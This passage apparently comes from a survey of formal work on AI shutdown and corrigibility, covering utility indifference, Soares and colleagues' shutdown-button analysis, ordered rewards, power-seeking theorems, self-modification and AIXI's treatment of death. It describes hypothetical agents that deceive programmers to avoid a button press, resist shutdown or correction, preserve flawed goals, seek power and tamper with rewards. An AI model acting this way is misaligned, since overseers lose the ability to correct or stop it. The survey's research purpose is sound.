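| Evolution strategies | 2.7 | Disables it | Avoids |

No algorithm tested behaved as desired in both gridworld tasks, one where the agent should accept being switched off and one where it should avoid whisky that makes its moves random. An agent that ignores overrides of its actions accepts the off switch, but for the same reason it doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself with the whisky. Designers can get both behaviors by choosing how to report each kind of override to the agent. For example, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky if the random moves are reported as a change in how the environment responds to the actions it chose.

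An agent that ignores interruptions in training may still cope badly after one. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to simulated drones that rely on memory because they see only part of the traffic. After a pilot or a safety system had temporarily taken over, the drone's memory held less usable information about its task, and the risk of a collision rose once the drone was back in control. The paper's best redesign reduced such collisions by 74 per cent.

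### Compensating the agent for shutdown

An older approach changes what the agent values instead of its learning rule. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard who can blow it up with explosives. A capable system that planned to defect would first secure the explosives. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would skip that step because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail, so the guard could still stop it.

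To get this indifference, Armstrong links the explosives to a random event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, that sets them off if the result is 1. Take all possible worlds that share the same history up to $X$, and let $U_1$ and $U_0$ be their average utilities when the result is 1 and 0. The new utility function equals the old one, $u$, if $X=0$, and otherwise

$$v = u - U_1 + U_0$$

Both outcomes now have the same average utility, $U_0$, so the agent's decisions before the event don't depend on how likely an explosion is. Making this change doesn't require understanding $u$. However, Armstrong warned that a self-modifying agent might not keep the correction.

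In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, applied the idea to a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause a press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its task. Giving the agent one utility function for its task and another for shutting down fails unless the two match closely. Suppose the task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, shutting down after a press is worth $c$, and the chance of a press is one half. By giving up 1 unit of task value, the agent can deceive the programmers and lower that chance to a tenth. Honesty is worth $5 + 0.5c$ and deception $8.1 + 0.1c$, so the agent prefers deception if $c$ is below 7.75. If it can instead raise the chance to nine tenths by giving up the same amount, it prefers to do so if $c$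 is above 10.25. The less task value the agent gives up by deceiving, the closer $c$ has to be to 10 for it to prefer honesty.

Compensation does the matching automatically. If $U_N$ is the utility of the task and $U_S$ the utility of shutting down, the agent that takes action $a$ and then sees a press receives $U_S$ plus

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,U_S \mid \text{press};\,a\,]$$

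The action $a$ is now worth $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a]$ whether or not someone presses the button. The agent shuts down when the button is pressed, and until then it acts like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press it. Safe interruptibility produces much the same behavior through the learning rule.

Soares and colleagues then proved two bad consequences of this attitude. An agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery plans as if the shutdown button will stay unpressed, so it won't give up any utility, however little, to make the machines respond to the button. The compensation even offsets the harm the machines would do after a press.

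The other consequence is that the agent may arrange to be shut down after bad news. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press}]$ is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't change the odds of heads and only shuts the agent down half the time. If the agent couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad news so that the programmers would press the button.

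Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about "no press" might fix the second problem, but that the first was central to the technique. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) described the limits more precisely. It calls an event riggable if the agent's policy can change the event's probability. Its method for making an agent act as if an event will never happen applies to events that are not riggable, but the arm makes the press riggable.

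One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies for riggable events is to replace the event with what would have happened under a fixed policy. In their example, a robot hands out age wristbands at a concert and later earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. It loses 1 for a wrong wristband, but staff check only one visitor in a hundred. A visitor who looks under age is under age with probability 2/3, so the expected penalty is less than 0.01, and the robot gives everybody a wristband. If its reward instead depends on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every identity card, it serves only people it believes to be old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this remedy doesn't work if people want the event to give them actual control over the agent, which is the purpose of a shutdown button. They propose a different construction for that case, but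 it needs substitute events that the agent can't rig.

### Ordered rewards

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) argues that the problem comes from putting everything into one reward. Its no-go proposition states that no agent that maximizes a discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five requirements from *Corrigibility* in every environment with the following three features. First, one action switches the agent off, after which it earns 0 forever. Second, another action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Third, some states are catastrophic for people but carry a positive reward.

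In the proof, switching off has value 0, so the agent refuses to switch off whenever it expects a positive return. If genuine rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that doesn't tamper can get a total discounted reward of at most 100, while tampering is worth more than 200. The agent also passes through a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach a large reward.

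These conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. The proposition fixes the reward for being off at 0, and compensation would change that value. It also assumes that the agent values the reward it will receive after tampering, which is not true of an agent that evaluates the future with its present reward function.

Nayebi's alternative has five rewards, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$ far enough apart that the task reward can't outweigh the others. This sum is still a single number. The design protects people because it rewards deference directly and heavily. Splitting the reward into parts mainly makes this easier to specify and check.

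For a single decision, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for approval and tells the truth. Waiting instead of acting gains $2\alpha_1$ and loses at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$, where $B$ is the largest possible task reward or penalty. With $B = 1$ and weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, the gain is 20 and the largest loss is 19. The result still holds if the learned rewards have small errors. It alone doesn't make the agent useful, since an agent that always asks can still do harm if the person approves everything. Earlier results about the off-switch game, which Nayebi extends, also depended on assumptions about the human.

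The theorem for repeated decisions is much weaker than it looks. It requires three safety margins, each a combination of the weights, to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$$

Nayebi concedes that larger weights alone cannot achieve this when the discount factor is 1/2 or more, and suggests limiting the size of the rewards. The ordering of the weights restricts the discount factor further. One of the margins is at most $\alpha_4$, which is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Such an agent places nearly 99 per cent of its total discount weight on the current step and the next one. Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these requirements, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

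### Is shutdown the right problem?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that formal results of this kind support the fear that people could not stop a dangerous system. Thorstad argues that the only case relevant to this fear is one in which an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and someone asks it to shut down. One of the paper's main targets is a theorem Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Under the theorem's six assumptions, an agent will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and will cause the button to be pressed if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

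Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, it learns that continuing may be disastrous. An agent with any respect for human wishes will also distinguish between obeying a request and defying one. For example, Thorstad's dog would like to eat things it finds in the street, but drops them when told to.

The objection is only as strong as the agent's concern for what people want, and corrigibility was meant for agents in which that concern has gone wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction, which starts drugging them. When the programmers protest, the agent learns that they disapprove but gets no evidence that the drugs fail to satisfy people, so it keeps resisting shutdown. Thorstad replies to such worries that an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want and still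 be far from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. How far training leaves an agent from ignoring such a warning is an empirical question that Thornley's theorem does not address.

Thorstad also notes that the proposed solutions reduce performance. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds to have no preference between a short run and a long one. Such an agent collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, but it chooses at random whether to prolong the run. If the short run offers one coin and the long run 100, it collects 50.5 on average, where an ordinary agent would collect 100. Thorstad argues that designers should know how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown before they accept such a loss.

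## Theorems on power-seeking by optimal policies

How strongly an agent would resist shutdown depends on what it values, and nobody knows what future agents will value. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues therefore asked whether avoiding shutdown is optimal for more reward functions than accepting it is. Their theorems compare all the objectives an agent might have, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns an agent with one given objective.

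Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued informally that a highly intelligent agent would seek survival and resources because both help with almost any goal. Critics replied that people who fear this are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim for MDPs in which the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and doesn't require the agent to have such instincts.

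### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the value an optimal agent could obtain from a state, averaged over reward functions, and write it in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R$ is the unnormalized optimal value for the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

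Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state with no exit has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there, it gets the larger of two draws, which is 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

### Counting permutations

In the smallest interesting case, an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to an end state A, where the agent stays forever. The right branch leads to a junction where it can choose between end states B and C. All rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. With a discount factor near 1, nearly all of the agent's return comes from the end state, so the agent goes to the one with the highest reward. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. An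 agent with a discount factor of 0 would compare only the rewards of A and the junction, so each branch would be optimal with probability 1/2.

The general theorem doesn't require independent rewards. A reward function's orbit is the set of functions produced by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any function in the orbit that makes A the best end state into one that makes B the best. A second swap restores the original, so different functions that favour the left always become different functions that favour the right. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many functions that favour the right as favour the left.

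In the 2021 theorems, "most reward functions" means only this, so "most" can be exactly half. The argument works only if the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one. For an arbitrary discount factor, the copy has to match step by step, which Turner and colleagues concede is hard to satisfy. The fork above does not meet this condition because only one branch has a junction. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, only the places where it can end up have to match, so many more environments qualify.

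This second version applies well to shutdown, which is usually modeled as a single state with no exit. Any other state in which the agent could stay forever is equivalent to it, so most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown. An agent that does so may pause along the way in states it can leave, but it must avoid shutdown altogether. If the agent could stay forever in any of 999 other states and all rewards are independent, the probability that shutdown is optimal is at most 1 in 1,000.

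Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample that the definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In one small environment with a discount factor of 1, the first action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the second to a state with 2/3, yet the second is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER is an average, which a few reward functions that yield high value can raise, whereas the probability that an action is optimal counts each reward function equally.

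### Decision rules that can be retargeted

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favours A over B, some permutation of the parameter makes it favour B. If $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then every orbit (the set of all permutations of a given parameter) contains at least $n$ times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. Excluding ties, the rule favours B for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the parameters in each orbit.

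The example is a simplified Pac-Man game. The character can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end the game with a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. For each rule, the table shows how many assignments make it more likely to choose survival and how many make it more likely to choose death.

| Decision rule | Survival | Death | Tie |
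|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, with strong weight on higher utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ignore utility and choose at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem also covers any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, such as quantilising from a uniform base distribution or drawing several options and taking the best. This generality makes "seek" a less fitting word. An agent following the last rule in the table survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and it is hard to say that such an agent is seeking anything.

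A rule that always picks the same outcome is not retargetable, and neither is an algorithm too weak to reach the alternatives. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the deep learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the game's items can make it go elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because a useful training method can teach many different tasks. In their view, the main reason agents in 2022 didn't resist deactivation was that they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour. That was a reasonable view at the time, and later shutdown tests of language models provide direct evidence about it.

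### What the count depends on

The number of permutations that favour an option depends on how the model divides the world into outcomes. In an example from Turner and Tadepalli, only one of five moves, climbing down a ladder, keeps a game character alive. If the decision rule assigns utilities to moves, four-fifths of the permutations favour a move that kills the character. If it assigns them to the situations the character can reach later, most permutations favour survival.

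In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses the same weakness against the shutdown result. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. In the fork above, let A be shutdown, which is optimal with probability 1/3. If the designers split A into eight states with independent rewards, one of the eight is optimal with probability 8/10. Either the danger is absurdly easy to fix, or a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike because they are so similar. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because the case against shutdown also relied on giving every state an independent reward. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, but anyone who applies it to a real machine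 has to justify the list of states first.

Thorstad's other main objection is that counting permutations of a reward function doesn't show which ones are likely to arise. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces someone who prefers robbing her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more permutations that favour crime. The person is no more likely to commit a crime as a result, because people don't acquire values through random permutation but through upbringing and moral learning. Turner and colleagues had already conceded that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, but they added that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to specify.

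POWER also differs from power over people, and is as useful to an agent that wants to save whales as to one that wants to rule the world. Seeking POWER can also make an agent careful. Turner and colleagues point out that optimal policies tend not to break a vase in a room immediately, because that would remove options. They conjecture, without proof, that optimal policies with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad adds that finding something useful is different from pursuing it by any means. For example, money helps with most human goals, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it.

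In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) observes that the theorems define power relative to a fixed environment. If the model lets an agent build industry in space, the agent might gain more by cooperating with people while it still depends on them than by fighting them for control of the Earth.

Turner came to doubt the approach for a different reason, which is that a trained network need not pursue reward. This point appears in a footnote in the 2022 paper, and Turner also raises it against Cohen's argument about tampering. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment, but still thinks the retargetability paper has a chance of applying to realistic training. Turner later regretted not stopping the work sooner, having found it implausible that a better understanding of power-seeking would decide whether alignment succeeds.

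### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to answer the objection that training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible ones. They assumed that a trained agent has learned some reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. More than one reward function may meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

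Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so permuting those rewards gives a goal that still fits the training. Suppose the agent reaches a new state from which it can either shut down or continue, but can't return to any state it saw in training. If a fitting goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent could keep revisiting makes it optimal to continue, provided the discounted number of visits to that state exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, this holds for any state up to 459 steps away in which the agent can remain. If $n$ states qualify, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the fitting goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so 99 such states give a share of at least 99 per cent.

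Much of this result comes from how the model rewards shutdown. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. No reward is negative, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions, so staying on never brings a penalty. Suppose nine other states are one step away, with independent rewards uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and 1 is then subtracted from every reward. Each further step now brings a penalty, and with a discount factor of 0.99, shutdown becomes optimal about 96 per cent of the time. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever, so subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policies are optimal.

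They also assume that training is equally likely to pick any of the goals that fit. A preference for simple goals would break this assumption, and so would a network that generalizes consistently from its training to new situations. Clark (2026) says in *The Veto Variable* that the paper replaces the idealization of optimality with one of compatibility with training. In an online discussion of the result, a critic objected that the assumptions would not hold for language models. The reply was that even loose motivations picked up from past rewards count as goals in a broader sense, and that an agent acting on them would probably show some power-seeking. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

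### Power without a reward at every step

Earlier proofs depended on particular kinds of reward and environment. Tarsney (2025) looked for a proof that doesn't in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a response to Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. Its power in a given position is the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about from there. Its utility function comes at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and allows every set of preferences except complete indifference.

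If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will take a risk to reach it. For example, an agent that can safely secure a value of 0.8 will gamble on a position worth 1 if the chance of ending up with 0 is below 20 per cent. But if the first position contains only a relabelled copy of the second one's lotteries, as in the symmetry theorems, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first, but not always more likely.

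Tarsney applies this to survival by assuming that a living agent that does nothing could produce the same results as a dead one, so survival never removes an option. Clark reports that Gallow, however, used another model and found that random desires make an agent somewhat more likely to keep its options open and its desires unchanged, but not more likely to protect its own survival. Gallow also warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney accepts that the proofs are elementary but argues that they are not empty, because they show that an agent may give up something else to gain power.

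The larger limitation is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that random agents tend to pursue can rank every pair of options, so in many situations such a notion gives no prediction without information about the agent's goals. The prediction is more useful when absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every lottery available, so no other position could be better for it, whatever its goals.

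## Self-modification and death

The power-seeking theorems count the goals that favour survival. A separate line of work examines how a single agent would act if its code could be changed. The first such study, Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), lets the environment read the agent's code but not write to it. Such an environment can offer what they call the Simpleton Gambit, a very high reward if the agent turns itself into a program that can only repeat one default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, a utility maximizer accepts a genuine offer, but it does very badly if it is mistaken about the offer. A reward-seeker that expects 0.6 per step from its work would accept a promised 1 per step if it were more than 60 per cent sure of receiving it and expected nothing if the promise were false.

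### The survival agent

In the companion paper that introduced the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write to the agent's code. Each action includes a proposed next version of its program, and the environment returns the version that will actually run. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still executes it. The agent can now die, meaning that it can lose the program that pursues its goal.

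For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step on which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves in exactly the same way in a special case, where the environment can replace the agent's code only with a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The reward-seeker sets the box to report 1 while its code is intact, so its reward always equals the survival agent's utility. Because it falsifies only its reward, it can still watch for threats.

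The argument covers an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, although they say that even the survival agent stops exploring in some environments.

The result also depends heavily on the simpleton setting the reward to 0. If the agent could lock the box at a reward of 1 before losing its code, it would collect the maximum either way and have no reason to protect itself. The reward-seeker protects the source of its reward, so it protects its code only as long as the reward depends on that code.

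The other agents fit the pattern less well. A goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeker has to choose between watching for danger, which causes prediction errors, and blinding itself with predictable input. The knowledge-seeker needs to stay intact to learn, but that alone doesn't satisfy it, so it does not reduce to a survival agent.

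### Three ways to judge a change of goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would voluntarily change itself. In their model, every action combines an ordinary action with a choice of the policy or utility function to use from the next step on. The agent can make any change at any time. Its beliefs and utility function don't depend on which changes it has made, so it gets no penalty for modifying itself. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a Q-learner follows one fixed rule for turning its history into actions.

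Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at step $t$, and $h_k$ the history up to step $k$. The three kinds of agent differ in how they value the future:

$$\text{hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}_{\text{current policy}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)$$

$$\text{ignorant: } \mathbb{E}_{\text{current policy}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)$$

$$\text{realistic: } \mathbb{E}_{\text{later policies}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)$$

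The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that modifying itself will change how it acts.

Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it earns an average of 0.6 per move when it tries to win, and would earn 0.1 if it chose its moves arbitrarily. The table gives each agent's estimate per move.

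| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. A utility of 1 at every step is the most any agent can get, so the replacement is always optimal for the hedonistic agent. Afterwards, its only goal may be to stay in operation so that it keeps receiving this utility. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to every modification, so it may damage itself by accident.

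For the realistic agent, the theorem states that on every history the agent actually produces, the policy $\pi_t$ then in force does as well as the original policy $\pi_1$ would have done, judged by the original utility function:

$$Q_1\big(h_{<t},\,\pi_t(h_{<t})\big) = Q_1\big(h_{<t},\,\pi_1(h_{<t})\big)$$

The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than the original policy, and an optimal agent doesn't choose it. The agent may still switch to a program that does the same thing faster, or to one that would act badly only in situations that can never arise. Hibbard had proved in 2012 only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true for the ignorant agent.

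Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", and the theorem does assume what is hard to achieve, an agent that evaluates every possible successor correctly. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, must instead prove that a rewrite of its code is beneficial before making it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that such agents run into the limits of systems that reason about themselves. If an agent has too much power to trust its own proofs, its reasoning becomes inconsistent and it may approve obviously bad changes, while an agent with too little can't approve even obviously good ones.

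The theorem also implies that a realistic agent preserves its original utility function whether or not it is the right one, so the agent resists designers who try to correct a mistake in it. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function over time, it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. If its designers made it explore more than is optimal for maximizing expected utility, it may remove the exploration. The theorem does not rule out the chess program hacking the board to report wins, since that changes the program's inputs but not its utility function.

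Some of the later designs against reward tampering accept corrections because they share the ignorant agent's indifference. This indifference also gives an agent no reason to avoid breaking itself, so a designer who relies on it has to prevent accidental self-damage by other means.

### Small errors that grow

No real agent optimizes perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but let the agent's first choice fall short of the best one by up to ε. They proved that the expected loss from step $t$ onwards can then reach

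$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most any agent could lose, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99 and utilities between 0 and 1. The proof is that a loss of $\delta$ beginning at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step, and the agent's first choice guarantees only that this discounted loss is at most ε.

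For ε = 0.01, the possible loss doubles about every 69 steps. It reaches 1 after about 460 steps and the maximum of 100 after 917. An agent could therefore adopt a successor that works perfectly for 917 steps and then never does anything useful again, because the loss measured from the start is less than 0.01. A fixed policy that is within 0.01 of optimal after every history could never lose more than 0.01.

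These figures are averages over possible histories, and an unlucky history can be far worse. The agent may immediately adopt a successor that fails completely after an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, since the expected loss is also just under 0.01.

A lower discount factor speeds up the decline. At 0.9, the guarantee is vacuous after 66 steps. Short horizons weaken the incentive to seize the reward signal, but they also make the agent give little weight to what self-modification will turn it into.

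Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that optimize perfectly with faulty knowledge, and found that their losses don't grow. Such an agent keeps doing what is best by its own lights and never changes in a way that it considers worse. The constant loss can still be large:

- If the utility function is off by at most 0.001 per step, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 100.
- If the agent's probabilities for the next percept are off by at most 0.001, the bound is 18 out of 100, and it is at most twice the true worst case.
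- If the agent uses a discount factor of 0.99 where its designers would use 0.999, it can lose about 867 out of 1,000. It slightly prefers earning 1 for the next 69 steps and nothing afterwards to earning nothing for 69 steps and 1 forever after.

The exponential decline is a worst case. The theorem shows that the agent's objective allows the decline, but not that anything pushes the agent toward it. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. They suggest studying random errors instead of errors with a fixed maximum. How much the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that little about later steps, they have lost only 0.01. But if they added the discount factor to make planning feasible, the agent may be useless or worse for nearly all of its working life.

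### Missing probability as death

The agents so far lose their code but go on receiving percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a definition of death that was already present in AIXI. Because of the halting problem, no procedure can weed out the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing percepts. The probabilities that the mixture gives to the next percept may therefore add up to less than 1, which makes it a semimeasure and not a true probability distribution. Martin and his co-authors read the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying:

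$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

A policy maps a history ending in a percept to an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent can never act again. "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that, for an agent that maximizes value, this is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. The 0 follows from the definition of value, which sums rewards only over the futures that continue.

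To see one consequence of this, suppose an agent knows its environment and has a discount factor of 0.99. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. A risky action gives 0.9, but the probabilities of its percepts add up to only 0.95. A third action always switches the agent off. The table shows the total discounted value of each course of action, first with these rewards and then with 1 subtracted from every reward.

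| Course of action | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe action | 60 | −40 |
| Always the risky action | 14.4 | −1.6 |
| Switch off at once | 0 | 0 |

The order reverses completely because the value of death stays at 0 while the other values fall. In an environment without missing probability, subtracting 1 would lower every value by the same 100 and would not change the agent's behavior. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value, and that an agent with only negative rewards takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available. The self-preserving agent still risks death when doing so has a higher expected value. If the risky action killed it only once in a thousand times, always taking that action would be worth about 82, and the agent would prefer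 it to the safe one. The reversal disappears if the designers add an explicit death state and shift its reward along with the others.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. The rewards would make the agent want to die, so it would destroy itself once it was capable enough, before improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

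AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the danger. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually takes, goes to zero whatever the true risk. For every risky environment there is a safe twin in which the same probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. Each time the agent survives a 5 per cent risk, the weight of the risky environment relative to its twin falls by 5 per cent. After 100 such steps it has fallen by a factor of about 169, although the next step is as dangerous as the first. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment over its twin, and the agent can't observe its own death.

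How worrying this is depends on how many agents survive that long. In the example, only about 1 in 169 survives the 100 steps, so agents this badly misled are rare. The agent also continues to believe in dangers it has never tried. If one action is always safe and another leads over a cliff, an agent that never jumps learns nothing about jumping, because the risky environment and its twin agree about everything it sees. It comes to expect that it will live forever, but it does not conclude that it cannot die.

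### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program in the mixture may stop because it is a poor predictor, even though the world continues. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every probability distribution that fills the gap and values a policy by the worst of them. The Choquet integral, a form of expectation for non-additive probabilities, gives this worst-case value.

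If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst way to fill the gap is a reward of 0 forever, so standard AIXI behaves the same on both readings. The readings give different results when the lowest possible reward isn't 0. In the table above, rewards lie between −1 and 0, so the worst continuation is −1 forever. The three courses are then worth −40, −85.6 and −100, which restores their original order, and the agent is no longer suicidal.

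Interpreting missing probability as ignorance rather than death can also make an agent take more risks. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the first action gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction before any reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3, so the agent takes the first. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes it will still get at least 1 per step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. Always taking the second action is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes it, which is a mistake if the interaction really does end.

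Wyeth and Hutter mainly want to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward, and the pessimistic reading has a technical advantage for this. For suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the value of a policy from below. Under the death reading, this is not possible in general when rewards can be negative. The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can't make much difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that doesn't discount and can claim a single prize worth $1 - 1/t$ at any step $t$ always does better by waiting one more step.

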